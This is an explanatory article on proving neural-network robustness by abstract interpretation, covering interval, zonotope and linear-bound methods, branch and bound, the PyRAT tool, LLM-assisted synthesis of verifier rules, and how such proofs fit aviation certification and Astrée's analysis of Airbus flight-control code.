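# Formal robustness evaluation of industrial AI systems and abstract interpretation as certification evidence

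## Robustness, certification and what a proof adds

Formal robustness evaluation uses mathematical proof to establish that a neural network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region, whereas testing checks the outputs only for chosen inputs. Makers of aircraft, satellites, factory equipment and energy plants are interested in such proofs because an authority or a customer has to accept their products as safe, and a neural network is hard to check by the usual means. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a reviewer can compare the code with the specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that a network's rules come from training data, so the specification also has to cover the data and the learning process. Abstract interpretation, a theory for calculating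 with whole sets of values instead of single ones, is one of the main techniques for computing the proofs.

### Networks and adversarial examples

A feed-forward network is a chain of simple calculations. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, after which the network is an ordinary but very long formula. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. A regression network outputs a quantity, such as a distance or a load.

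Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0), the first hidden layer gives 1 and 1, the second gives 4 and 1, and the outputs are 4 and −9, so the network predicts class 1. This test covers only that input. ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are never negative, y₁ is never below zero, and y₂ is never above zero. Class 2 can therefore at best tie with class 1, whatever the input. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and uses only the signs of the numbers. For networks of industrial size, a program has to do the reasoning and track ranges as well as signs.

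Such proofs are useful because models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, a weakness that researchers first observed in 2013. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change and makes the model give the wrong output. Often a person cannot tell the two inputs apart. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the classification from a red traffic light to a green one.

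Robustness matters even when nobody is attacking the system. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that classify faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. They took a recording of a fault at the lowest of three urgency levels, added noise worth 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, and estimated how far the noise could shift the network's inputs. A verification tool found an input within that range that the network puts at the middle urgency level. An error like this misleads the ground station about how soon the wheel may break.

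### Local and global properties

Local robustness is the absence of such inputs near one given input. For a classifier f and an input x it has the form:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: class of f(x′) = class of f(x)

Here, ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest distance the property allows. A common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any single input value. The region is then a box centred on x with sides of length 2ε. For an image with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, every pixel may rise or fall by up to 1% of full scale, all at once and independently.

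A regression network has no classes, so the property needs a tolerance τ on the output as well:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ

If a network estimates a distance at 1,500 metres and the tolerance τ is 20 metres, the property holds when every input in the box produces an estimate between 1,480 and 1,520 metres. Engineers have to set the size of the box, ε, from knowledge of the sensor, and τ from how much error the rest of the system can tolerate, because the mathematics does not determine either value.

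Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term "maximal safe radius" for the largest ε at which the property still holds. A proof at a given ε shows that this radius is at least ε, and an adversarial example at distance d shows that it is less than d.

The sign argument above establishes a global property, which covers the whole input space or the whole domain in which the network will work. Strict robustness works poorly as a global property. A classifier that uses two classes has a boundary between them, and inputs on either side of it get different classes however close they are, so only a network that gives the same class everywhere meets the strict definition everywhere. Useful global properties therefore tend to link a described set of inputs to an output. Longuet and colleagues, for instance, looked for conditions on the shape of an input under which their network always assigns a particular fault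 class, without starting from any recorded example.

### Why sampling cannot cover a region

Testing every combination of ten values per input takes 10⁵, or 100,000, runs for a network with 5 inputs, which a computer finishes quickly. With 100 inputs it takes 10¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 3 × 10⁸³ years at a billion runs a second. Even 100 inputs is few, since a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. Testing only the two extreme values of each of the 100 inputs still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, roughly 10³⁰, and could miss the worst case, which need not lie at an extreme.

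Even the feasible grid leaves gaps. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1 and three ReLU neurons, which computes

1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.44) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.46)].

Suppose a network's output is zero except for inputs between 0.44 and 0.46, where it climbs to 10 and falls back. An engineer who tests it at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 sees ten zeros. Trained networks seldom contain such a neat spike, but adversarial examples occupy similarly narrow regions, which random noise can miss for a long time. Sampling can estimate how often the network fails on inputs like the sampled ones, but it cannot rule out a failure.

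### What a verifier can return

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns one of three results: the property holds, a counterexample, or unknown. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes these as 1, −1 and 0. For a classifier, the verifier usually checks margins, meaning the output for the right class minus the output for each other class. If every margin stays above zero throughout the box, the classifier never chooses a wrong class there. A positive lower bound on the smallest margin is enough to prove this, so the verifier does not have to compute that margin exactly.

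Suppose the true smallest margin in one box is 0.8 and the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound of 0.3, which proves that the property holds. In another box the true smallest margin is 0.4, but the computed bound is −0.2. The network is robust there too, but the bound is too loose to prove it, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Bounds are loose because the method uses an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can reach and possibly some that it cannot.

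A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Loose bounds don't affect soundness, because a property that holds for the larger set also holds for the smaller set inside it. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Neither quality is worth much alone. For example, a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes branch and bound, the usual way to make an incomplete method complete. Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller ones, bounds each separately, and keeps splitting those that remain unresolved. The number of subproblems can grow very fast, so in practice a complete verifier also returns "unknown" when it runs out of time. The satellite networks each had a single hidden layer of ten neurons, and at that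 size the tool always reached a conclusion.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof has no such quick check, so anyone who relies on it is relying on the verifier. Soundness therefore matters more than completeness in safety work, because a false "proved" can put an unsafe part into service, whereas an unnecessary "unknown" wastes engineering time. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) surveys the proof tools that aircraft makers use on conventional flight software and likewise names soundness, along with automation, as one of the two qualities that matter most there.

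### Certification and its evidence

Tambon and colleagues use "certification" to mean a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. For aircraft in the European Union, the third party has been the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) since 2003. In the United States it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer produces the evidence and the authority judges it. EASA's *Aircraft certification* sets out four steps. First, the manufacturer presents the design, and the safety rules in force on the date of application apply. Second, EASA and the manufacturer agree on how to show compliance with each requirement. Third, the manufacturer demonstrates compliance, which is the longest phase. Fourth, EASA issues the certificate if it is satisfied with the results. Evidence can be analysis, simulation, ground tests such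 as firing birds at the structure, flight tests or other means that EASA accepts. A proof about a neural network would be a form of analysis.

How much evidence an authority wants depends on what happens if the part fails. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs each level of failure severity with a probability.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
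|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Flight testing cannot demonstrate the last figure, because showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, a disciplined process for setting requirements, checking that they are right and verifying the design against them. Again, the more severe the effect of a failure, the more rigorous the process must be. DO-178C,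 the standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 where the effect would be minor. Other industries have similar scales. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives four levels, with a failure probability per hour of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ at level 1 and between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4.

The FAA also wants the manufacturer to justify the assumptions, data sources and techniques in any analysis that supports a claim of "extremely improbable", its term for the bottom row. For a robustness proof, the manufacturer would have to justify the choice of ε, the region and the verifier separately, because the proof takes them as given.

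The region has to relate to the conditions in which the component will work. For a machine-learning component, EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD gives the range and distribution of each operating parameter under which the component should work as intended. For a camera system that looks for runways, it might state distances, approach angles, times of day and visibility. The parameters can depend on one another, so that, for example, the permitted distance shrinks as visibility drops. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA makes the ODD central to its approach without telling developers how to define one, and proposes a tabular language for doing so.

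### Limits of any robustness proof

A proof covers only the stated region, and the region covered by a local proof is small compared with an ODD. If each of 5 inputs runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, filling the domain takes 50⁵ boxes, or about 310 million. For 100 inputs it takes around 10¹⁷⁰, so box-by-box proof, like sampling, becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. A verifier can sometimes settle one large box in a single step, which makes full coverage realistic for systems with a handful of inputs. Full coverage is infeasible for images, so the manufacturer can only provide proofs around selected examples. A box of small pixel changes around a runway image also excludes the same runway in fog, because fog changes many pixels a great deal.

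The proof also covers only the stated property. Local robustness means that the network's answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct. The two-output network above is robust at (1, 0) for any ε below 1, but it is useless for telling two things apart because class 2 never gets the higher score. Some definitions, including the formal one in Kwiatkowska and Zhang, require agreement with the known correct label instead of the network's own answer. This excludes stable wrong answers at labelled examples, but it cannot help with inputs in service, which arrive without labels. Longuet and colleagues avoided the problem by running their proofs only on recordings that the network had already classified correctly.

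The system described in a proof can also differ from the one that runs. Urban and Miné warn that a tool may be sound only for exact real numbers, not the rounded ones that a processor uses, and that its makers must say so. A network is also usually one part of a longer calculation. In the satellite system, ordinary code turns the raw recording into a histogram, which is the network's input, and Longuet and colleagues knew of no tool that could analyse that code. They estimated the range of possible histograms from ten noisy copies of each recording. Their proofs hold for every histogram in that range, but real noise could still produce one outside it.

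## PyRAT: how abstract interpretation bounds a neural network's outputs

PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's outputs by abstract interpretation. CEA, a French public research organisation that works on nuclear and other energy technologies, has developed it since 2019, and Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) describe how it works in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. A network with two inputs is enough to show the main steps:

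y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1.

The true range of y is 0 to 2. When x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, they add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one of them is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. When neither is positive, y is 0. Suppose an engineer needs proofs that y ≤ 3.5 and that y ≤ 2.5. Both limits hold, but a method can prove each one only if the upper bound it computes is no higher than that limit. Checking every combination of signs works for two neurons but is infeasible for thousands, so verifiers start with a coarser method.

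### Sound approximation

Cousot and Cousot (1977) set out the theory in *Abstract interpretation* as a way to analyse ordinary programs, whose variables can take too many values to list. The method replaces sets of values with simple descriptions and calculates with the descriptions.

- A concrete set is a set of actual values, such as all the inputs (x₁, x₂) in the example.
- An abstract element is a finite description of a set. For a box, it consists of a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
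- Concretisation, written γ, turns a description back into the set of all values that fit it.
- An abstract transformer f# takes a description of the inputs to an operation f and returns a description of its outputs. (The "transformer" networks behind language models are unrelated.)

A transformer is sound if, for every abstract element a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

To be sound, the description of an operation's output must cover every value the operation can produce. For a ReLU with inputs between −2 and 2, the interval [0, 2] is exact. The interval [0, 3] is loose but sound, while [0, 1] is unsound because an input of 1.5 gives an output of 1.5, which it excludes.

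Sound steps can be chained. If a₀ covers all the inputs in a region X, the first layer's transformer returns an a₁ that covers the first layer's outputs, the second returns an a₂ that covers the second layer's outputs, and so on to the last layer. The final description therefore over-approximates everything the network can produce from X. If it lies within the safe limits, so do the real outputs. Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

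The classical theory links concrete sets and descriptions through a Galois connection, which gives every concrete set a single tightest description. Cousot notes in the overview *Abstract Interpretation* that each operation then also has a best possible transformer, which the designer can aim for. Boxes allow such a connection because every bounded set has a smallest box around it, but polygons don't, because one can always cut a bit more off a corner of any polygon around a disc. Lemesle and colleagues note that the method still works without a Galois connection, provided that each operation has a sound transformer.

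Cousot also explains that no automatic tool can be complete for programs in general, because the problem is undecidable. Feed-forward networks are easier to analyze because they have no loops, so the analysis takes a fixed number of steps. For ReLU networks, a complete method exists.

### Intervals and AI2

The simplest abstract domain is the box, which gives each quantity an interval. To add two intervals, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends. ReLU never decreases, so it can be applied to each end separately. In the example:

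1. x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie in [−2, 2].
2. After the ReLUs, each neuron lies in [0, 2].
3. The sum y lies in [0, 4].

The bound of 4 proves neither y ≤ 3.5 nor y ≤ 2.5. For y to reach 4, both neurons would have to equal 2 at once, but the first equals 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1. The intervals don't record that the neurons share an input. Lemesle and colleagues give a shorter example: if x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although x − x is always zero. Intervals are fast to compute, taking only about twice as much work as running the network once.

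Gehr, Mirman and colleagues brought abstract interpretation to neural networks in 2018 with *AI2*. Earlier verifiers turned the whole network into logical constraints and passed them to a solver, which limited them to small networks. Urban and Miné describe the first of these, by Pulina and Tacchella, who tested it on a network with three hidden neurons and found that increasing the precision tenfold made the constraints a hundred times larger. *AI2* instead passes abstract elements through the network one layer at a time. Its ReLU transformer splits the incoming shape where the neuron's input is zero, sets the negative part to zero, keeps the positive part, and encloses both results in one new shape. With boxes, this turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2], as above.

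AI2 could prove robustness for convolutional networks, the usual type for images, with 53,000 neurons. It took minutes on networks where Reluplex, a leading solver-based tool, took hours. Gehr and colleagues found that AI2 could prove substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes, and even stronger properties with small collections of zonotopes. Urban and Miné add that the advantage over boxes was smaller on the largest convolutional networks.

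### Zonotopes and the ReLU band

In the zonotope domain, each quantity is a centre plus multiples of error terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. Different quantities can share an error term, which records that they depend on each other. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so the inputs to the two neurons are ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂. Sums and multiplications by fixed weights are exact in this domain.

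ReLU needs an approximation only when its input z can be either positive or negative. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on z. The neuron is stable if l ≥ 0, in which case it passes z through unchanged, or if u ≤ 0, in which case it always returns zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the graph of ReLU bends between l and u. Two parallel lines can enclose the graph over this range.

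The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is a = u/(u − l) and its height at z is u(z − l)/(u − l). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above a line that joins two of its points. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin, so its height is az. It stays below ReLU because a is less than 1: for positive z, az is less than z, and for negative z, az is negative while ReLU is zero. Therefore

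az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ az + b, where b = −ul/(u − l).

The middle of this band is az + b/2, and ReLU is never more than b/2 away from it. The transformer can therefore replace ReLU(z) with az + b/2 + (b/2)ε, where ε is a new error term for that neuron. PyRAT takes this rule from DeepZ, which succeeded AI2 and verified networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons.

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so a = 1/2 and b = 1. The calculation becomes:

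- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) → ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₃
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) → ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₄
- y → 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄

The ε₂ terms cancel because this form keeps the relation that the intervals lost. The range is the centre plus or minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which gives 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. The upper bound of 3 proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5.

The lower bound is now worse, since y can't be negative and the intervals had given 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Tsao, 2024) gives a teaching example in which the zonotope is also tighter at one end and looser at the other. The goal is to prove that the output is at least 0.5. Intervals put the output between 0.44 and 1.08, which fails to prove this, while zonotopes put it between 0.54 and 1.15, which succeeds. The true values lie in both ranges, so a verifier can keep the better bound at each end.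 PyRAT always runs the box domain alongside the others for this reason, and would obtain [0, 3] for y.

### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly, another successor to AI2, gives each neuron a numerical range and two linear expressions in earlier neurons, one a lower bound on the neuron's value and the other an upper bound. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the same line as before, u(z − l)/(u − l), which is z/2 + 1 in the example.

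To bound y, DeepPoly works backwards from the output, a procedure known as back-substitution. It replaces each ReLU with its linear bound, then each neuron's input with the weighted sum that produces it, until only the network's inputs remain:

y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound is tighter because the analysis substitutes numbers only at the end. Substituting the neurons' upper limits one step earlier would give 2 + 2 = 4, the same bound as interval arithmetic. When a neuron's coefficient is negative, the output's upper bound depends on the neuron's lower expression instead of its upper one, so both expressions matter in larger networks.

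The lower expression can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, because these lines never rise above ReLU. If both neurons in the example use the same α, the lower bound is y ≥ 2αx₁ ≥ −2α. A slope of 1 gives −2, the zonotope's slope of ½ gives −1, and a slope of 0 gives the exact answer, 0. DeepPoly uses a slope of 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise, so that there is less area between the upper and lower lines. Urban and Miné found that DeepPoly is generally faster than DeepZ and often strictly more precise. A later version for graphics processors was up to 170 times faster and handled networks with 967,000 neurons.

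CROWN computes closely related linear bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it and improves each lower slope α by gradient methods like those used in training. The search can stop at any time, because every permitted slope gives a valid bound. Engineers usually describe such tools as "bound propagation" and explain them in terms of optimisation, but they also fit the 1977 theory, with the pair of linear bounds as the abstract element and the rule for each layer as a sound transformer. Lemesle and colleagues call CROWN's domain mathematically equivalent to the polytope domain that DeepPoly uses. A certification argument must therefore show that every layer's rule is sound, whichever description it uses.

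Better lines can't reduce the example's upper bound to less than 3. The tightest convex shape around a single unstable ReLU is the triangle between its graph and the upper line, and even with triangles for both neurons, the largest possible y is 3. A tighter upper bound requires treating the neurons together. The inequality y ≤ 1 + x₁ holds throughout the input square, because y is convex and equals 1 + x₁ at all four corners. It gives y ≤ 2, but no method that approximates each neuron separately can derive it. Urban and Miné describe a framework called k-ReLU that approximates groups of neurons jointly, which made DeepPoly more precise, with an average running time of less than eight minutes.

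### Why the error grows with depth

Each step in the interval calculation above was the best possible for its inputs, yet the final range was twice as wide as the true one. *Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* (2026) notes that applying best transformers in sequence does not generally produce a best transformer for the whole sequence. For machine code, the paper addresses this by computing one transformer for several instructions together. In a neural network, the losses of precision can build up over many layers.

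With intervals, this can happen quickly even in purely linear layers. If one layer computes the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂, and the next computes the sum and difference of those two results, the outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂. Each lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. Each further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the computed range is 1,024 times too wide. Zonotopes and back-substitution handle these layers exactly, so they lose precision only at the nonlinear steps.

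Precision lost at one ReLU can cause further losses at the next. Suppose a later neuron in the example computes ReLU(y − 2.5). Its true output is always zero, because y never exceeds 2. A verifier that has only the bound y ≤ 3 must allow inputs up to 0.5, so it treats the neuron as unstable and gives it a new error term. If the next layer multiplies this neuron's output by 10, the error can add 5 to the computed output. The band also widens with the input range, and doubling both l and u doubles b.

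### Branch and bound

Splitting reduces these losses, because ReLU is easier to approximate over a short range. PyRAT can split the inputs or the ReLU neurons. When it splits inputs, it cuts the range of one input into parts and analyses each part separately. Halving x₁'s range in the example gives two subproblems:

- For x₁ between −1 and 0, both neurons' inputs lie in [−2, 1]. The upper line is (z + 2)/3, so y ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3.
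- For x₁ between 0 and 1, both neurons' inputs lie in [−1, 2]. The upper line is 2(z + 1)/3, so y ≤ 4(x₁ + 1)/3 ≤ 8/3.

The overall bound is now 8/3, or about 2.67, which is still too high to prove y ≤ 2.5. Only the second half needs more work. Splitting it at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof.

Splitting x₂ at 0 instead would also give 8/3, but in both halves, so twice as much work would remain. PyRAT splits the input with the largest product of range width and influence on the output, and it reads that influence from the abstract element. In the zonotope for y, x₁ has a coefficient of 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 0, so PyRAT would split x₁.

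Input splitting can bring the bound arbitrarily close to 2, but never exactly to 2. The corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 lies on the line where x₁ + x₂ changes sign, so any box around that corner, however small, contains inputs on both sides and leaves the first neuron unstable.

ReLU splitting divides the inputs exactly along that line. The verifier analyses the network twice, once assuming that a chosen neuron's input is negative and once assuming the opposite. In each case the neuron is linear, so it needs no approximation. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron is zero and the second is at most 2, so y ≤ 2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, and the verifier has to split the second neuron too. Then y equals 2x₁ when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and x₁ + x₂ when x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Both are at most 2, so the overall bound is exactly 2.

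| Method | Upper bound on y | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zonotopes | 3 | Proved | Unknown |
| Linear bounds | 3 | Proved | Unknown |
| Linear bounds, x₁ split at 0 | 8/3 | Proved | Unknown |
| Linear bounds, x₁ split at 0 and 0.5 | 2.4 | Proved | Proved |
| Both neurons split by sign | 2 | Proved | Proved |

The sign assumptions are also useful as constraints. Where both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, and the input range alone gives a lower bound of −2. But in this case x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least zero, so subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only make y smaller:

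y ≥ 2x₁ − λ₁(x₁ + x₂) − λ₂(x₁ − x₂), for any λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0.

Setting both multipliers to 1 cancels everything on the right and gives the exact bound, 0. Setting both to ½ leaves x₁ on the right and gives −1, a looser but still valid bound. PyRAT stores such constraints in constrained zonotopes and searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent. Lemesle and colleagues avoid using an ordinary optimisation solver for this search because solvers slow down on large networks and their rounding errors can make a bound unsound. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the same kind of multiplier.

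ReLU splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks. A network has finitely many neurons, so there are finitely many combinations of signs, and within each combination the network is one linear formula over a region with flat sides. The verifier can find that formula's exact maximum. If the maximum exceeds the limit, the input that produces it is a real counterexample. If no combination has a maximum above the limit, the property holds. The argument doesn't apply to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, because no finite number of splits makes them linear.

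With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 50 neurons that is about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36,000 years to check at a thousand per second. Most branches end early, as one did in the example, but computing the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method rules out exponential growth. Input splitting can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so it suits networks that read a few sensor values and works badly on images.

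Urban and Miné report two results suggesting that the size of the input region affects verification performance more than the size of the network does. The running time of MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on optimisation, depended strongly on the number of unstable neurons and not on the total number of neurons. For a method that represents sets of images, tested on large image classifiers, the size of the input region affected performance most. A large network may therefore be easy to verify for tiny disturbances but infeasible to verify for realistic ones.

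### Using PyRAT

A user gives PyRAT a trained network and a property. The network is normally in ONNX, a common exchange format, though PyRAT also has more limited support for Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch files. The property can be a file in VNN-LIB, a standard language for such properties, or a few lines of text or Python that give a range for each input and a condition on the outputs.

PyRAT handles fully connected and convolutional layers, connections that skip layers, common activation functions, and multiplication or division of one layer by another. It also handles rounding to whole numbers, which matters for networks that run on small onboard processors. In the zonotope domain, rounding adds an error term of at most half a unit. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch of an image, are hard to approximate directly, so PyRAT rewrites them using the identity max(a,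 b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. At the end of 2024, its developers still listed better approximations for transformer and recurrent networks as future work.

When a property compares outputs, as classifier robustness does, PyRAT also adds a layer to the end of the network. This layer computes the difference between the outputs before PyRAT turns the zonotope into plain ranges. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate this with two outputs, y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁, and the property y₀ ≤ y₁. Taken separately, the outputs range over [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], which overlap and so don't prove the property. Their difference, y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2, is never positive, so the property holds.

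Before the analysis, PyRAT tries random inputs and adversarial attacks, since a single failing input is enough to disprove the property and takes less computation than a proof. It then runs the network on the abstract elements and splits the problem if necessary. Besides the usual three results, it can return "timeout".

The user chooses the domain, and more precise domains take longer. Each unstable neuron adds an error term to a zonotope, and every later operation takes longer as the number of terms grows. PyRAT can merge terms to save time, which loosens the bounds but keeps them sound. A hybrid zonotope adds terms that can only be −1 or 1, which lets it represent a ReLU network exactly. Computing the output range then requires solving a hard optimisation problem with whole-number variables, so for now this works only on small networks. Large analyses run faster on graphics processors,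 but PyRAT's protection against rounding errors works only on ordinary processors.

Industrial users have applied PyRAT to different problems. In Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy industrial AI, it was used to prove local robustness for image classifiers with inputs of up to 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Technip Energies, an engineering company, used it to check safety properties of networks that detect broken mooring lines. Airbus and CEA used it on collision-avoidance networks that calculate in 8-bit integers, and sought to go beyond local proofs to cover the networks' operational design domain (ODD).

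### Automating the construction of verifiers

Someone has to design a new transformer for each new activation function, prove it sound and turn it into fast code. Researchers have recently automated parts of all three tasks. A group at the University of Illinois started with a specialised programming language, presented in *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024). A designer writes the rules for a single neuron, much as they would appear in a paper, in tens of lines (about 20 for DeepPoly) instead of the thousands in existing tools.

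Short rules are easier to check by machine. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProveSound, which passes the soundness condition to a solver for logic and arithmetic. For DeepPoly's ReLU rule, the solver must prove that 0 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for all l < 0 < u and every z between them. Back-substitution is harder to check because it can pass through any number of layers in a network that isn't yet known. ProveSound therefore uses a symbolic network that represents every arrangement to which the rule could apply, so one proof covers networks of any depth. The proof covers only the mathematical rules, so a programmer can still make mistakes when coding them by hand.

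*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes Neuton, which generates the code automatically. The rules describe one neuron, but fast code has to process whole layers as tables of numbers, and the conversion can introduce errors without warning. For instance, code that multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n table can match the list to the table's rows or to its columns, and both versions run, but only one follows the rule. Neuton infers the right version from the rule, and its developers proved that the translation preserves the rule's meaning. They tested it with eight verification methods on 32 networks. One new method, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 and was at least as fast on half of them.

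*Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (2025) notes that handwritten transformers for general numerical domains always return the same sound answer for a given input, even though infinitely many exist. It proposes transformers that a gradient search can tune for precision or speed, much as α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes.

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write the rules known as abstract transformers. The model proposes a rule in ConstraintFlow, ProveSound checks it, and a failed check returns counterexamples and a score for how far the rule is from being sound. One test used HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. Llama 4 Maverick first proposed the line joining the function's values at the two ends of the input range as both the upper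 and the lower bound. For inputs from −4 to 4, this line is 0.125 above the function at −3 and 0.125 below it at 3, so neither bound is sound. The model used such errors to correct its rule over several rounds, while GPT-5 found a sound rule without needing counterexamples.

GPT-5's rules were as precise as the handwritten ones where those existed. For functions without a handwritten rule, GPT-5's rules could certify from about 12% to 100% of correctly classified images, depending on the function and the network.

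The solver couldn't handle three smooth functions, GELU, ELU and the sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked those by hand. Their account of GELU wrongly assumes that the function always rises, and so takes its range from its values at the two ends of the input interval. GELU falls to about −0.17 near an input of −0.75 before it rises. For inputs from −2 to 0, the values at the ends are about −0.05 and 0, so a range based on them leaves out reachable outputs. A verifier that used this rule would be unsound, and the paper's figures of 94% to 100% for GELU networks would not count as proofs.

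## Aviation certification: from flight-control code to learning assurance

Airbus used abstract interpretation on flight-control software years before anyone applied it to neural networks, and later aviation standards set out how the proofs it produces can count towards certification. Those standards assume that people write software from explicit requirements. Trained networks learn their behaviour from data, so the authorities are working out what evidence to accept for them. EASA started from general objectives, while the FAA started from individual applications.

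### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control code

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Cousot (2007) reported that the primary flight-control software had 130,000 lines in its first version for the Airbus A340 and a million lines for the A380. A single bad calculation in such a program can be disastrous. IEEE CSS (2019) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed on its maiden flight because of an arithmetic overflow, a result too large for the memory reserved for it.

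Overflow, division by zero and reading past the end of an array are run-time errors. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001 to prove that C programs contain no such errors. Astrée over-approximates everything a program can do, so it reports every possible run-time error but sometimes also reports errors that can't happen.

According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée automatically proved that the A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC and produced no false alarms. Airbus was using Astrée on the A380's code by the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft first flew. IEEE CSS reports that the A380 analysis took 14 hours, again without false alarms. The A380 program was more than seven times as long as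 the A340's and took about ten times as long to analyse, possibly on a different computer.

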